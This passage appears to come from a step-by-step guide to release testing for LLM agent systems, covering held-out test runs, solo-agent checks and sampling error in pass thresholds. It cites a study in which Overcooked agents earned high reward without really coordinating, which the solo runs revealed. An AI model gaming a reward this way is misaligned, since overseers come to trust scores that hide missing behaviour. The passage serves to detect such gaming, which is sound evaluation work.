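9. Run the release test on the reserved questions. Record the final score and the role test, then run each agent alone. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, the Overcooked agents that earned a high reward without coordinating delivered four and two meals when working alone. In a kitchen that required cooperation, agents delivered nothing alone and about 7.6 meals together.
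10. Allow for sampling error when deciding whether to release. If a reader must follow at least 85% of altered passages, a score of 87% on 200 questions isn't convincing, because its standard error is about 2.4 points. Repeat the test after any change to a prompt, a model or the retriever.
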